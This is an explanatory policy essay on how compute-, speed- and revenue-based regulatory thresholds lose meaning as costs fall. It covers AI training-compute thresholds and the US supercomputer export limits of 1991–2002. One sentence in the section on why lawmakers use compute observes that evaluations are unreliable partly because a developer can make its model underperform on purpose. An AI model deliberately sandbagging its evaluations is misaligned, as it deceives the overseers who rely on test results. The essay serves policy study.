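# How Long Size- and Cost-Based Thresholds Stay Meaningful as Costs Fall

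## What a size threshold does and how falling costs change it

A size threshold is a number in a law or regulation above which a duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. Rules on dangerous technology rely heavily on such thresholds. In the 1990s, American export rules for computers depended on how fast the machine could calculate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Other thresholds are based on the number of people in a dataset, the length of a DNA order or a company's revenue.

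The number in a size threshold is nearly always a *proxy*, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the risk or capability that concerns lawmakers. Performing many multiplications, for example, is not harmful in itself. A proxy matches the risk or capability only loosely, even when a legislature first adopts it. The match also changes as costs fall, because the threshold gets cheaper to reach and the same risk or capability becomes possible below it.

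### Why lawmakers reach for a number

A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than a rule to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article on rules whose proxies stop working, takes this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, along with the terms *over-inclusive* and *under-inclusive*. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers actors or products that pose little of the risk it was meant to address, and under-inclusive if it leaves out some of that risk. The same rule can be either, depending on its purpose. The article also uses H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The ban is over-inclusive if its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, because it also covers vehicles that burn no diesel, but under-inclusive if its purpose is to keep out loud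 music, because it misses loudspeakers that are not in vehicles.

For AI the usual proxy is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this proxy in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and much of their case is about timing. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, from the planned design and the amount of data, and will do so anyway because a large run costs millions. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing inside the model. Tests of what a model can do come later and need skilled testers. The test results swing with small changes in the wording of a prompt, and a developer can make its model underperform on purpose.

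A high threshold also exempts small actors such as start-ups and university groups, because training runs that large are too expensive for them. Cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of operations. At Heim and Koessler's admittedly optimistic rental price, and excluding staff, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts this exemption as a safeguard in itself, and recommends keeping consumer-scale hardware out of many compute-based rules to limit the risks to privacy and the risk of concentrating power.

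A size threshold also leaves little room for dispute. Apart from some disagreement over what to count, it is clear whether a training run passed 10^26 operations, whereas two competent testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes the goal as a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with the risk. Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critical primer from the AI developer Cohere, acknowledges that outsiders can verify compute, that it applies across different systems and that it is often available early.

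A compute threshold is convenient, but it measures risk only indirectly. Training compute tracks a model's prediction error, error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that every link is loose and that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy". Compute also doesn't measure where people use a model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* points out that a low-compute system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a high-compute model that never leaves the laboratory. Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler propose that crossing a compute threshold should trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that the test results should decide the expensive ones. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) is more sceptical and recommends that rules target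 uses and impacts, and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. That advice seems to suit a hiring tool better than a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

### Operations, speed, dollars and people

*FLOP* counts the total operations in a computation, while *FLOP/s* measures how many operations a machine performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a nominal speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week at that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 10,000 running for a year. A FLOP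 threshold treats both projects the same because it counts only total operations.

A FLOP/s threshold instead covers the machine, so an export official can apply it at the point of sale, before the buyer has run any computation. But a buyer could link many machines, each below the limit, into one that far exceeds it.

Dollar thresholds usually serve as a proxy for a developer's resources, whereas training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities. Under California's frontier AI law, a "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Revenue shows who can afford to comply, but it is a weak guide to who is building something dangerous. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report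 on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that a working group convened by California's governor cautioned against basing a rule's scope only on properties of the developer, because such a rule may miss key players.

Thresholds that count people are more closely tied to harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess systemic risks once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment for processing "on a large scale", which most member states have defined as a specific number of people whose data is involved.

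### Three rates and an invented example

Let T be a threshold in operations, and C the cost of reaching T on the day the rule takes effect. What becomes of the threshold then depends on three yearly rates:

- **p**, the factor by which the price of an operation falls. If p is 1.4, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as it did a year earlier. The amount of computation a dollar buys is *price-performance*.
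- **a**, the factor by which *algorithmic efficiency* improves. If a is 3, a developer can reach the same capability after a year with a third of the operations.
- **g**, the factor by which the largest projects grow, measured in operations.

After t years:

- reaching the threshold costs C/p^t;
- the capability that T once stood for needs T/a^t operations;
- that capability costs C/(p·a)^t, because it takes fewer operations and each of them is cheaper;
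- a largest run that began at T has grown to T·g^t.

The real values are uncertain, especially for a: *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The numbers in this example are therefore invented, only to show how the formulas behave. Suppose T is 10^26 operations, C is $100 million, p is 1.4, a is 3 and g is 5. After three years, reaching the threshold costs about $36 million. The capability that first took 10^26 operations now takes about 3.7 × 10^24, which cost about $1.35 million. If the largest run was at the threshold to begin with, it is now 125 times that size.

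At these rates, the cost of reaching the threshold falls tenfold in just under seven years, while the cost of the capability it stood for falls tenfold every nineteen months. How long the threshold "lasts" therefore depends on which cost is meant.

Suppose the rule had instead set its threshold at $100 million of training cost. In year three that sum buys 2.7 × 10^26 operations, and each operation also achieves more, so the resulting model would have cost about $7.4 billion at the start. A dollar threshold keeps the group of regulated developers fairly steady, but the capability of models that fall below the threshold rises fastest under this kind of rule. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost over $100 million. In the invented example, a 10^26 run in year three costs $36 million, so such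 a test would not cover it, even though the resulting model would be far more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they wrote the bill.

A count of people hardly depends on a at all. If someone steals a database of a million genomes, a million people are exposed, whether collecting the genomes cost a billion dollars or ten million. Falling prices push more holders over such a line, but those holders bring the harm with them. (Better analysis may still make each record more revealing, so even this kind of number is not wholly stable.)

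The formulas assume that each rate is constant, though no technology improves at a constant rate for long. They also treat price and efficiency as separate, though some advances involve both. For instance, chips that work with shorter numbers speed up training only if programmers find ways to train models at that lower precision.

### More actors below, a moving frontier above

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models who gains from falling costs. Hardware prices determine how much compute a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute produces. Together they determine what the paper calls compute investment efficiency, the performance a developer gets for a given investment. Its growth over time is the product of the growth in these two rates, p·a. In one of the paper's examples, training an image classifier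 to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a combined factor of nearly 4 a year.

Rising efficiency has two effects in this model. The *access effect* is that a given performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment yields more performance over time, so actors who already spend heavily advance further. The same factor, (p·a)^t, determines the size of both effects. It is about 74 in the invented example, so the old capability costs about 1/74 of what it did, and $100 million now buys what would have cost about $7.4 billion.

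Pilz and colleagues describe how a hypothetical "Capability X" spreads to three kinds of actor. A large investor reaches it first. As efficiency improves, a company with a moderate budget reaches it, and later an individual does. By then the large investor is well past it. The basic version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. The paper then drops these assumptions one by one. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, both of which widen the gap. Releasing a model's trained parameters narrows it, since anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training.

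The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can improve on them very little. A smaller advantage matters for safety too, because Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one, so the weaker model could remain dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

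### Which way to move the line

The invented threshold is now both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. It misses projects that spend $1.35 million to reach the capability that once required a run at the threshold, because they use only a twenty-seventh of the operations that trigger the rule. It still covers a $36 million project that is far behind the largest run. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that any well-specified compute threshold is likely to develop both problems soon after it takes effect.

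The claim that the rule became over-inclusive needs a qualification, though. Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper chips let more actors cross a threshold but do not change the risk from a model that crosses it. Better algorithms, if anything, make a model at the threshold more capable. Someone who cares only about a model's absolute danger could therefore deny that the rule became over-inclusive over those three years. The claim holds if the lawmaker also meant to spare smaller developers or to watch the newest and least understood models, or if experience has since shown that models of the old size do little harm.

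How to revise the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. With the same invented numbers, a regulator in year three could choose any of the following revisions. The last column gives the number of operations it would have taken to match a model at the threshold using year-zero methods, which researchers call *effective compute*.

| What the regulator does | Line in operations | Cost of reaching it | Effective compute at the line |
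|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the number alone | 10^26 | $36 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Lowers it to follow the old capability | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.35 million | 10^26 |
| Raises it to follow the old cost | 2.7 × 10^26 | $100 million | 7.4 × 10^27 |
| Raises it to follow the largest run | 1.25 × 10^28 | $4.6 billion | 3.4 × 10^29 |

After only three years, the highest of these thresholds is more than 3,000 times the lowest, and each is a faithful update of the original rule under some interpretation of its purpose.

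The access effect is the main argument for lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that if a developer can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, "then the threshold must be lowered". The performance effect favours raising it. Large investors usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and a threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps a regulator's attention on those investors. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing these few developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and that governments should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. On this view, a high threshold gives governments warning but does not stop the capability from spreading.

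Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold, and don't settle on one direction. If the aim is to hold capability constant, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. But efficiency gains also let more small developers build a powerful model, and a lower threshold would impose duties on all of them and give the regulator more cases to handle. Heim and Koessler also treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. If society gets better at absorbing attacks and failures, a given capability poses less risk, and the threshold can fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise. Falling prices are a reason only to raise it, which keeps the number of regulated actors manageable but means accepting more risk.

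Lowering the threshold works only up to a point, because each cut brings in more developers with smaller machines, which are harder to monitor. *The Closing Window* argues that if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible, wherever the threshold was set.

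## How the computer export limit was set, 1991–1998

Fast computers have civilian uses, but they also help governments design nuclear weapons, break codes and plan military operations. The United States therefore required exporters to get a licence before selling computers above a set rated speed to many countries. Export officials were already dealing with small, hard-to-monitor machines in the early 1990s, and ordinary computers got faster every year and kept catching up with the limit.

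In an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a subpanel wrote that advances in both high-performance and mainstream computing had made static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. It wanted a more reasonable way of indexing performance levels. The main panel did not count the appendix among its own findings. The government kept fixed thresholds and raised them from time to time, then commissioned a study, finished in 1995, of where a fixed threshold could still work.

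### A rating calculated from the design

The limits applied to a computer's *composite theoretical performance*, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (*MTOPS*). "Composite" means that one figure covers all of a machine's processors together, and "theoretical" means that the figure comes from the design, not from a timed run. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the rules in *Export Controls* (1998). According to the report, a higher rating indicates greater raw speed in principle, but not how fast a given machine runs a given application.

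A program reaches the theoretical speed only if every processor is busy all the time. Real programs leave processors waiting for data from memory or for results from other processors. Trying millions of possible keys to a code involves little waiting, because each processor can work alone. Simulating an explosion involves more, because what happens in one region depends on neighboring regions, so the processors have to keep exchanging results. Two machines with the same rating can therefore take very different amounts of time to do the same job.

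GAO calculated that the 3,967 fast computers American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997 had the same total rating as about 37,000 PCs with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip. That is about nine PCs for each exported machine, but nine unconnected PCs cannot run one tightly linked simulation. The rating was still useful to export officials because anyone with a computer's specifications could calculate it in advance, as is also possible with training compute.

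Harold Johnson presented GAO's findings to a Senate subcommittee in September 1998. He testified that the government still controlled computers of 195 MTOPS in 1993 and then raised the level to 1,500, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). By the time he spoke, one PC with a Pentium II chip was rated at 408 MTOPS, more than twice the 1993 limit.

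An export limit needed the cooperation of other countries that made fast computers, above all Japan. The United States and Japan had coordinated their controls since 1984 under an arrangement known as the Supercomputer Regime. Japan and Germany also belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which 33 states exchanged information on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. German and Japanese officials told GAO that they, too, controlled sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to certain destinations. But foreign officials said they did not enforce American rules on the resale of American computers exported without a licence.

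### Where a speed limit can work

The Commerce and Defense Departments jointly commissioned the 1995 study, *Building on the Basics*, from Stanford University. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) set out to test the premises behind controlling fast computers and to suggest workable limits. Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott had worked on the subject before. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) had discussed whether such computers could be controlled. The Russian co-authors included the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre.

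The method rests on three premises, restated in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a follow-up study that applies and extends the method. One premise is that some problems important to national security require fast computers, without which a country can solve them only in severely degraded form or not at all. If a weapons designer can do the same work on a PC, denying him a supercomputer achieves nothing.

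A second premise is that some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such applications. A fast computer is of little military use to a government that lacks the necessary scientists, programs or test data. The third premise is that fast computers have features that make effective control possible. The case for a limit requires all three premises to hold.

To turn the premises into a number, the 1995 study looks for two bounds. The *lower bound* is the speed below which control fails, because machines of that speed are small, numerous and on sale everywhere. The *upper bound* comes from military applications that need more speed than that. With L for the lower bound, U for the speed an important application needs and T for the limit, the condition is:

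L ≤ T < U

If the limit T is below L, it covers machines that nobody can keep track of, and if it is above U, a buyer can run the application on a machine that needs no licence. Once L has risen past U, no value of T avoids both problems, and a limit can no longer restrict access to that application.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged the lower bound by six factors, which GAO lists:

- the computer's power;
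- how easily an owner can upgrade it;
- its physical size;
- the number of units made and sold;
- whether the maker sells directly or through resellers;
- the price of an entry-level system.

A room-sized machine that the maker sells directly to a few dozen customers is easier to trace than a cabinet that resellers ship by the thousand. The study did not set an exact cut-off for each factor. It gave a range of 200 to several thousand for the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult.

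They also used a rule of thumb that a computer becomes uncontrollable after two years on open sale. By then customers are replacing it with newer models, and the original seller may no longer know where the old ones are. The rule also allows some forecasting, because the machines now entering the market indicate where the lower bound will be in about two years.

On this basis the paper put the lower bound in 1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that it would reach 7,000 by 1997. Controlling computers slower than 7,000 MTOPS would, according to the paper, be too expensive for government and industry. Attempts would become less and less effective, damage the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry unreasonably.

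For the upper bound, they surveyed the American government's own uses of fast computers, asking how much speed each needed and how critical that speed was. Many applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others at 10,000 or above. In 1995 this left a gap of 2,000 to 3,000 MTOPS below the first group. They forecast that this gap would be gone by 1997, and that a limit could then protect only the applications at 10,000 and above.

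The same figures give a rough estimate of how long the second gap would last. If the lower bound took two years to rise from 4,000–5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, it grew by 18% to 32% a year. At that pace, it would pass 10,000 between 15 months and just over two years later. New applications that need more speed could keep a gap open at higher speeds, but no limit could then control the computers needed for the older ones.

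Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart expected two developments in parallel computing, which splits a problem among many processors, to make export control even harder. *Scalability* lets an owner speed up a machine by adding processor boards or fitting better processors. Owners could already do this with some models without the maker's help or knowledge, so a buyer could import a machine below the limit and later upgrade it past the limit. *Clustering*, which links many PCs or workstations to work on one task, threatens any limit on single machines.

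### The January 1996 tiers

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for *Building on the Basics*, the study provided much of the basis for the change and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan. Under the new policy, most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS no longer needed a license. Above that level, the limit depended on the destination and, for tier 3 countries, also on the buyer.

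| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence | When extra safeguards could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 20,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for civilian buyers | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
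| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Almost always, under a virtual embargo | Not applicable |

Officials assigned each country to a tier by six criteria, including any weapons programmes of concern, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its export controls and its relations with the United States. Safeguards could include limits on who used the computer and inspection of its logs.

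Two of the limits match figures in the Stanford study. The tier 3 civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS matches the study's forecast of the lower bound for 1997, and the tier 2 limit of 10,000 is where its faster group of military applications began. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers in tier 3 is harder to explain, because it was well below the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS that was already uncontrollable according to the study. Officials could neither explain the figure to GAO nor produce a document showing how they had arrived at it. They may have reasoned that a known weapons laboratory deserves scrutiny whatever it buys, but such a rule depends more on knowing the buyer than on the machine's speed.

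Under the reform, a company selling to tier 3 had to judge for itself whether its customer was civilian or military and keep records of every export above 2,000 MTOPS. Some officials and industry representatives doubted that companies had enough information to make that judgment, especially in China. After American computers turned up in Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes, Congress returned part of the responsibility to the government. From February 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. Commerce also had to check afterwards that each computer was where it was supposed to be.

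The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, a fall of 89%. Applications fell from 459 to 125. Over the same period, recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the minimum speed counted rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the reform may not account for all of these changes.

Export figures show that 2,000-MTOPS computers had become ordinary. Of the 3,967 machines that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997, 58% were rated between 2,000 and 3,000 MTOPS, and only 8% exceeded 7,000. Nearly three-quarters went to tier 1 countries. Requiring a licence at 2,000 MTOPS for every destination would have been far too broad, and most of the paperwork would have been for sales to allies. Tier 3 countries bought 220 machines, all without individual licences, including 77 that went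 to China and 19 to India.

### Was the lower bound real?

GAO examined how the executive branch had reached its decision, not what the limit should have been. It requested the National Security Council's data and analyses from the interagency talks but did not get them. Its main criticism was that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence or analysis to show that computers at the levels it named were uncontrollable. The study assumed that some machines leaked to countries of concern and asserted that the cost of preventing this was no longer tolerable, but it never estimated that cost.

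The missing estimate matters because the authors defined "uncontrollable" as a relationship between how difficult machines are to control and how much government and industry are willing to spend on tracking them. The lower bound is therefore partly a political choice. Spending more on inspectors and records could lower it, and so could a better licensing procedure. The authors' follow-up proposed reviewing each computer at the highest speed an owner could upgrade it to, which would deal with hidden upgrades. GAO cited such changes as evidence that the machines were controllable.

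GAO then examined *foreign availability*, whether a buyer could get a comparable machine from a supplier outside American control. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow American rules, dominated sales abroad. Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third gave figures only by region. One German company had sold several machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, while a British one had never sold outside the European Union. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS, though it had announced one of 13,000 that American officials could not confirm. India's probably reached about 2,000, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than that.

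The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept that made little sense in open, global markets. It said that tens of thousands or even millions of relevant computers were already in use worldwide, but gave GAO no documents to support the claim of millions. GAO pointed out that Commerce had written in its own March 1998 annual report that the key to effective controls was setting limits above foreign availability.

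GAO and the Stanford study were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether Japanese or German firms would supply China if American firms did not, while the Stanford study examined whether anyone could keep track of American computers after their sale. GAO's findings support the study on that question. One exporter listed "resale" as the end use of several computers, and officials at another said that their company's foreign customers resold machines to unknown buyers. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what it was calculating, and China had not allowed inspections before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. However, no agency gave GAO any evidence that a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit.

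Clustering is stronger evidence against GAO's position. In a later review, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO itself said that controlling individual machines was ineffective because countries of concern could link many uncontrolled ones. The Stanford study's lower bound was poorly documented, but the study seems to have been right that the bound was rising and that linked machines would undermine the limit.

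### What buyers could do with the machines

GAO's other criticism concerned the upper bound. The two departments had asked the Stanford authors to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the study covered only American uses. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically, and the study recommended that it start. The executive branch raised the limits without waiting for such an assessment.

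The Defense Department disagreed, saying that it had considered the security risks and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. Senator Carl Levin put these statements to Johnson at the hearing, and according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Johnson accepted that other sources existed. They included an intelligence ranking of countries by their general proliferation activities and a technical feasibility study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. But none of the material GAO had seen covered how a particular country might use fast computers. Johnson also acknowledged that GAO could not judge whether the reform had harmed national security.

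Commerce's more basic objection was that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. It argued that many military applications ran well enough on slower machines that nobody could control, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's weapons industry. GAO asked for the research behind this view and received none. The Defense Department, in its list of militarily critical technologies, described high-performance computing as enabling modern warfare and as important to weapons of mass destruction.

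The Energy Department supplied part of the missing assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the reform, although its laboratories already had relevant information before the decision. It found that the value of a fast computer to a nuclear programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good test data. China stood to gain most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because it had already done so many tests. A new nuclear state would probably build only simple weapons, and a PC is enough for those. India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons that May, might now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

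These findings support GAO's criticism because they show that an upper bound drawn from American uses could be far too high for other countries and could change within weeks of a test. They do not show that a lower limit would have worked. The whole range that mattered for India and Pakistan was below the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS that the Stanford study classified as uncontrollable in 1995, so by its method no speed limit could have kept such machines from either country. But if GAO was right that nothing above 2,000 MTOPS was readily available from foreign sources, a licence requirement at that level could still have covered the upper two-thirds of the range.

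## How the computer export limit was raised and replaced, 1998 to today

In 1997 American companies sold fast computers without an export licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China. Congress responded that November in the yearly defence authorisation act, which created the ten-day advance notices and the follow-up inspections and set conditions for raising the limits.

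To raise a limit for tier 3 countries, the President now had to justify the change in a report to Congress. The report had to cover how widely computers with speeds between the old and new limits were available from other countries, every militarily significant use of those computers, and the effect of those uses on American security. When the President raised the computer speed at which exporters had to give notice, Congress had six months to review the decision before it took effect.

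### What the notices caught

Exporters filed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999). The reviewing agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead without a licence, required a licence application for 101 and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 applications, Commerce approved 16 and denied six. It returned the other 79 without a decision, sometimes because the exporter had missed a deadline for providing more information or had asked for the application back.

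An exporter whose application is returned still needs a licence, so the notices stopped about 9% of the proposed sales, at least in their original form. In some cases the exporter dropped the application and instead shipped a computer rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

Most of the objections were about the buyer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate body, objected to 39 sales to China, 29 involving telecommunications buyers that its officials linked to the Chinese military. Nine objections concerned buyers who had already received fast computers without a licence before the law took effect. Officials used the 2,000 MTOPS level to select sales for review, then judged them by what they knew about the buyer.

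In the first year, exporters shipped 390 computers that needed a follow-up inspection, and Commerce had inspected only 104 of them. Those 104 were all in the right place and nothing contradicted their declared use, though an unfinished inspection suggested that a distributor had resold two computers to a military user. Almost two-thirds of the uninspected computers were in China. By January 2002, more than 700 inspections were outstanding there because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could come.

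### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The tier 3 limits stayed the same for three and a half years and then rose five times in two and a half.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Slower machines judged uncontrollable; no documented basis for 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | Computers with eight and four Pentium processors, expected by July 2000 |
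| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
| Between August 2000 and January 2002 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Advances in computer technology, in general terms |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Itanium processors, expected in early 2002 |

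The civilian limit rose by a factor of about 27 in six years, so it doubled every 15 months on average. The military limit started lower and doubled every 11 months on average. The pace was uneven, and from July 1999 to January 2002 the civilian limit doubled about every six months.

Ordinary processors improved faster than the six-year average. The Pentium II PC that Johnson described to senators in September 1998 was rated at 408 MTOPS. In October 1999 an AMD Athlon reached 2,130 and a Motorola G4 2,469, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated between 3,000 and 4,000. On these figures, the rating of a good ordinary chip doubled every seven or eight months.

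Some of that growth came from the way officials calculated the rating. It counted the short-number operations that chip makers had added to cheap processors for multimedia, so it could overstate a machine's scientific speed by up to a factor of two. If the whole distortion applied to the chips of 2000 and none of it to the 1998 chip, the doubling time was 10 to 12 months, still shorter than 15 months.

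In October 1999, a single desktop processor exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit that still applied to military buyers, so for at least those customers the limit now covered ordinary office equipment. A computer with eight Pentium III Xeon chips, at 8,983 MTOPS, exceeded the civilian limit that the President had just replaced.

Officials set the new limits by estimating how fast a computer with a given number of processors would soon be. Intel expected four of its next Xeon chips to reach 6,250 MTOPS together and eight to reach 12,251, and the limits of July 1999 were just above those figures. The August 2000 limit was still based on an eight-processor machine, but the last increase, nearly sevenfold to 190,000 MTOPS, was based on one with 32. Up to a factor of four of that increase came from using more processors, and the rest came from faster chips.

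The six-month wait was too long for this schedule. The President announced a notice level of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. On 1 February 2000 he announced a level of 12,500, which took effect in August, the same month he announced 28,000.

### "Widely available" and "uncontrollable"

The President's July 1999 report concluded that there was no speed below which computers had no significant military use. The only argument left for the new limits was that computers below them were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable". GAO found neither term defined in law, regulation or the report. The Export Administration Act did define foreign availability, which required foreign supplies large enough to make the American control ineffective. GAO asked Commerce to write criteria for "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but Commerce replied that the terms required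 judgment.

Because the definitions were missing, claims differed widely. The Defense Department expected manufacturers to produce millions of four- and eight-processor computers. Defense and Commerce had both used an industry study that forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines for 2000. GAO thought the eight-processor machines might be controllable, since most would go to the United States and its allies, and customers had to return to the manufacturer to add processors.

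By the Stanford study's standard, though, tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Even the lower sales forecast was far above that range, so a definition based on the study might have supported the administration.

The evidence on availability came largely from the companies that wanted to export. Johnson (2000) testified in *Challenges and Changes For Controls on Computer Exports* that the executive branch had relaxed the limits because of manufacturers' forecasts about their next mass-produced processors, not actual sales. The forecasts behind the 1999 and 2000 limits at least concerned chips that were close to market.

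The forecast behind the 190,000 limit was wrong. Industry representatives had told Defense officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would be sold in large numbers starting in early 2002, and the President's report listed ten companies as makers. GAO contacted all ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing such a server as of May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because software and customers for such powerful machines were lacking. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

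Commerce could have checked the claim with a formal foreign availability assessment, but senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources. Demand was also small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. These figures weaken the argument that American firms would lose important sales unless the limit rose at once.

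The United States had also acted without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which still controlled computers above 28,000 MTOPS. American exporters could therefore sell machines without a licence that their foreign competitors could not. The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2002 to revise their list, and a year later Commerce raised the general level in its control list from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to match, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) from Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

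### The missing security assessment

The law required the President to assess what newly decontrolled computers would do for foreign militaries, but none of the President's reports that GAO reviewed from 1999 to 2002 did so fully. The 1999 report discussed how much American security depended on a strong computer industry. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, while a 1998 study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. Of those, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change had just opened to civilian buyers.

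For some applications, the computing power used can be compared directly with the export limit. Johnson (2000), in *National Security Risks and Revisions to Controls on Computers*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. They had used a 21,000 MTOPS machine to simulate how sound travels through a submarine and the water around it. The 1995 Stanford study had called for strict control of some important applications at 20,000 MTOPS and above. When Johnson spoke in February 2000, the civilian limit had just risen to 20,000 MTOPS, and six months later it rose above the 21,000 MTOPS used for the submarine simulation.

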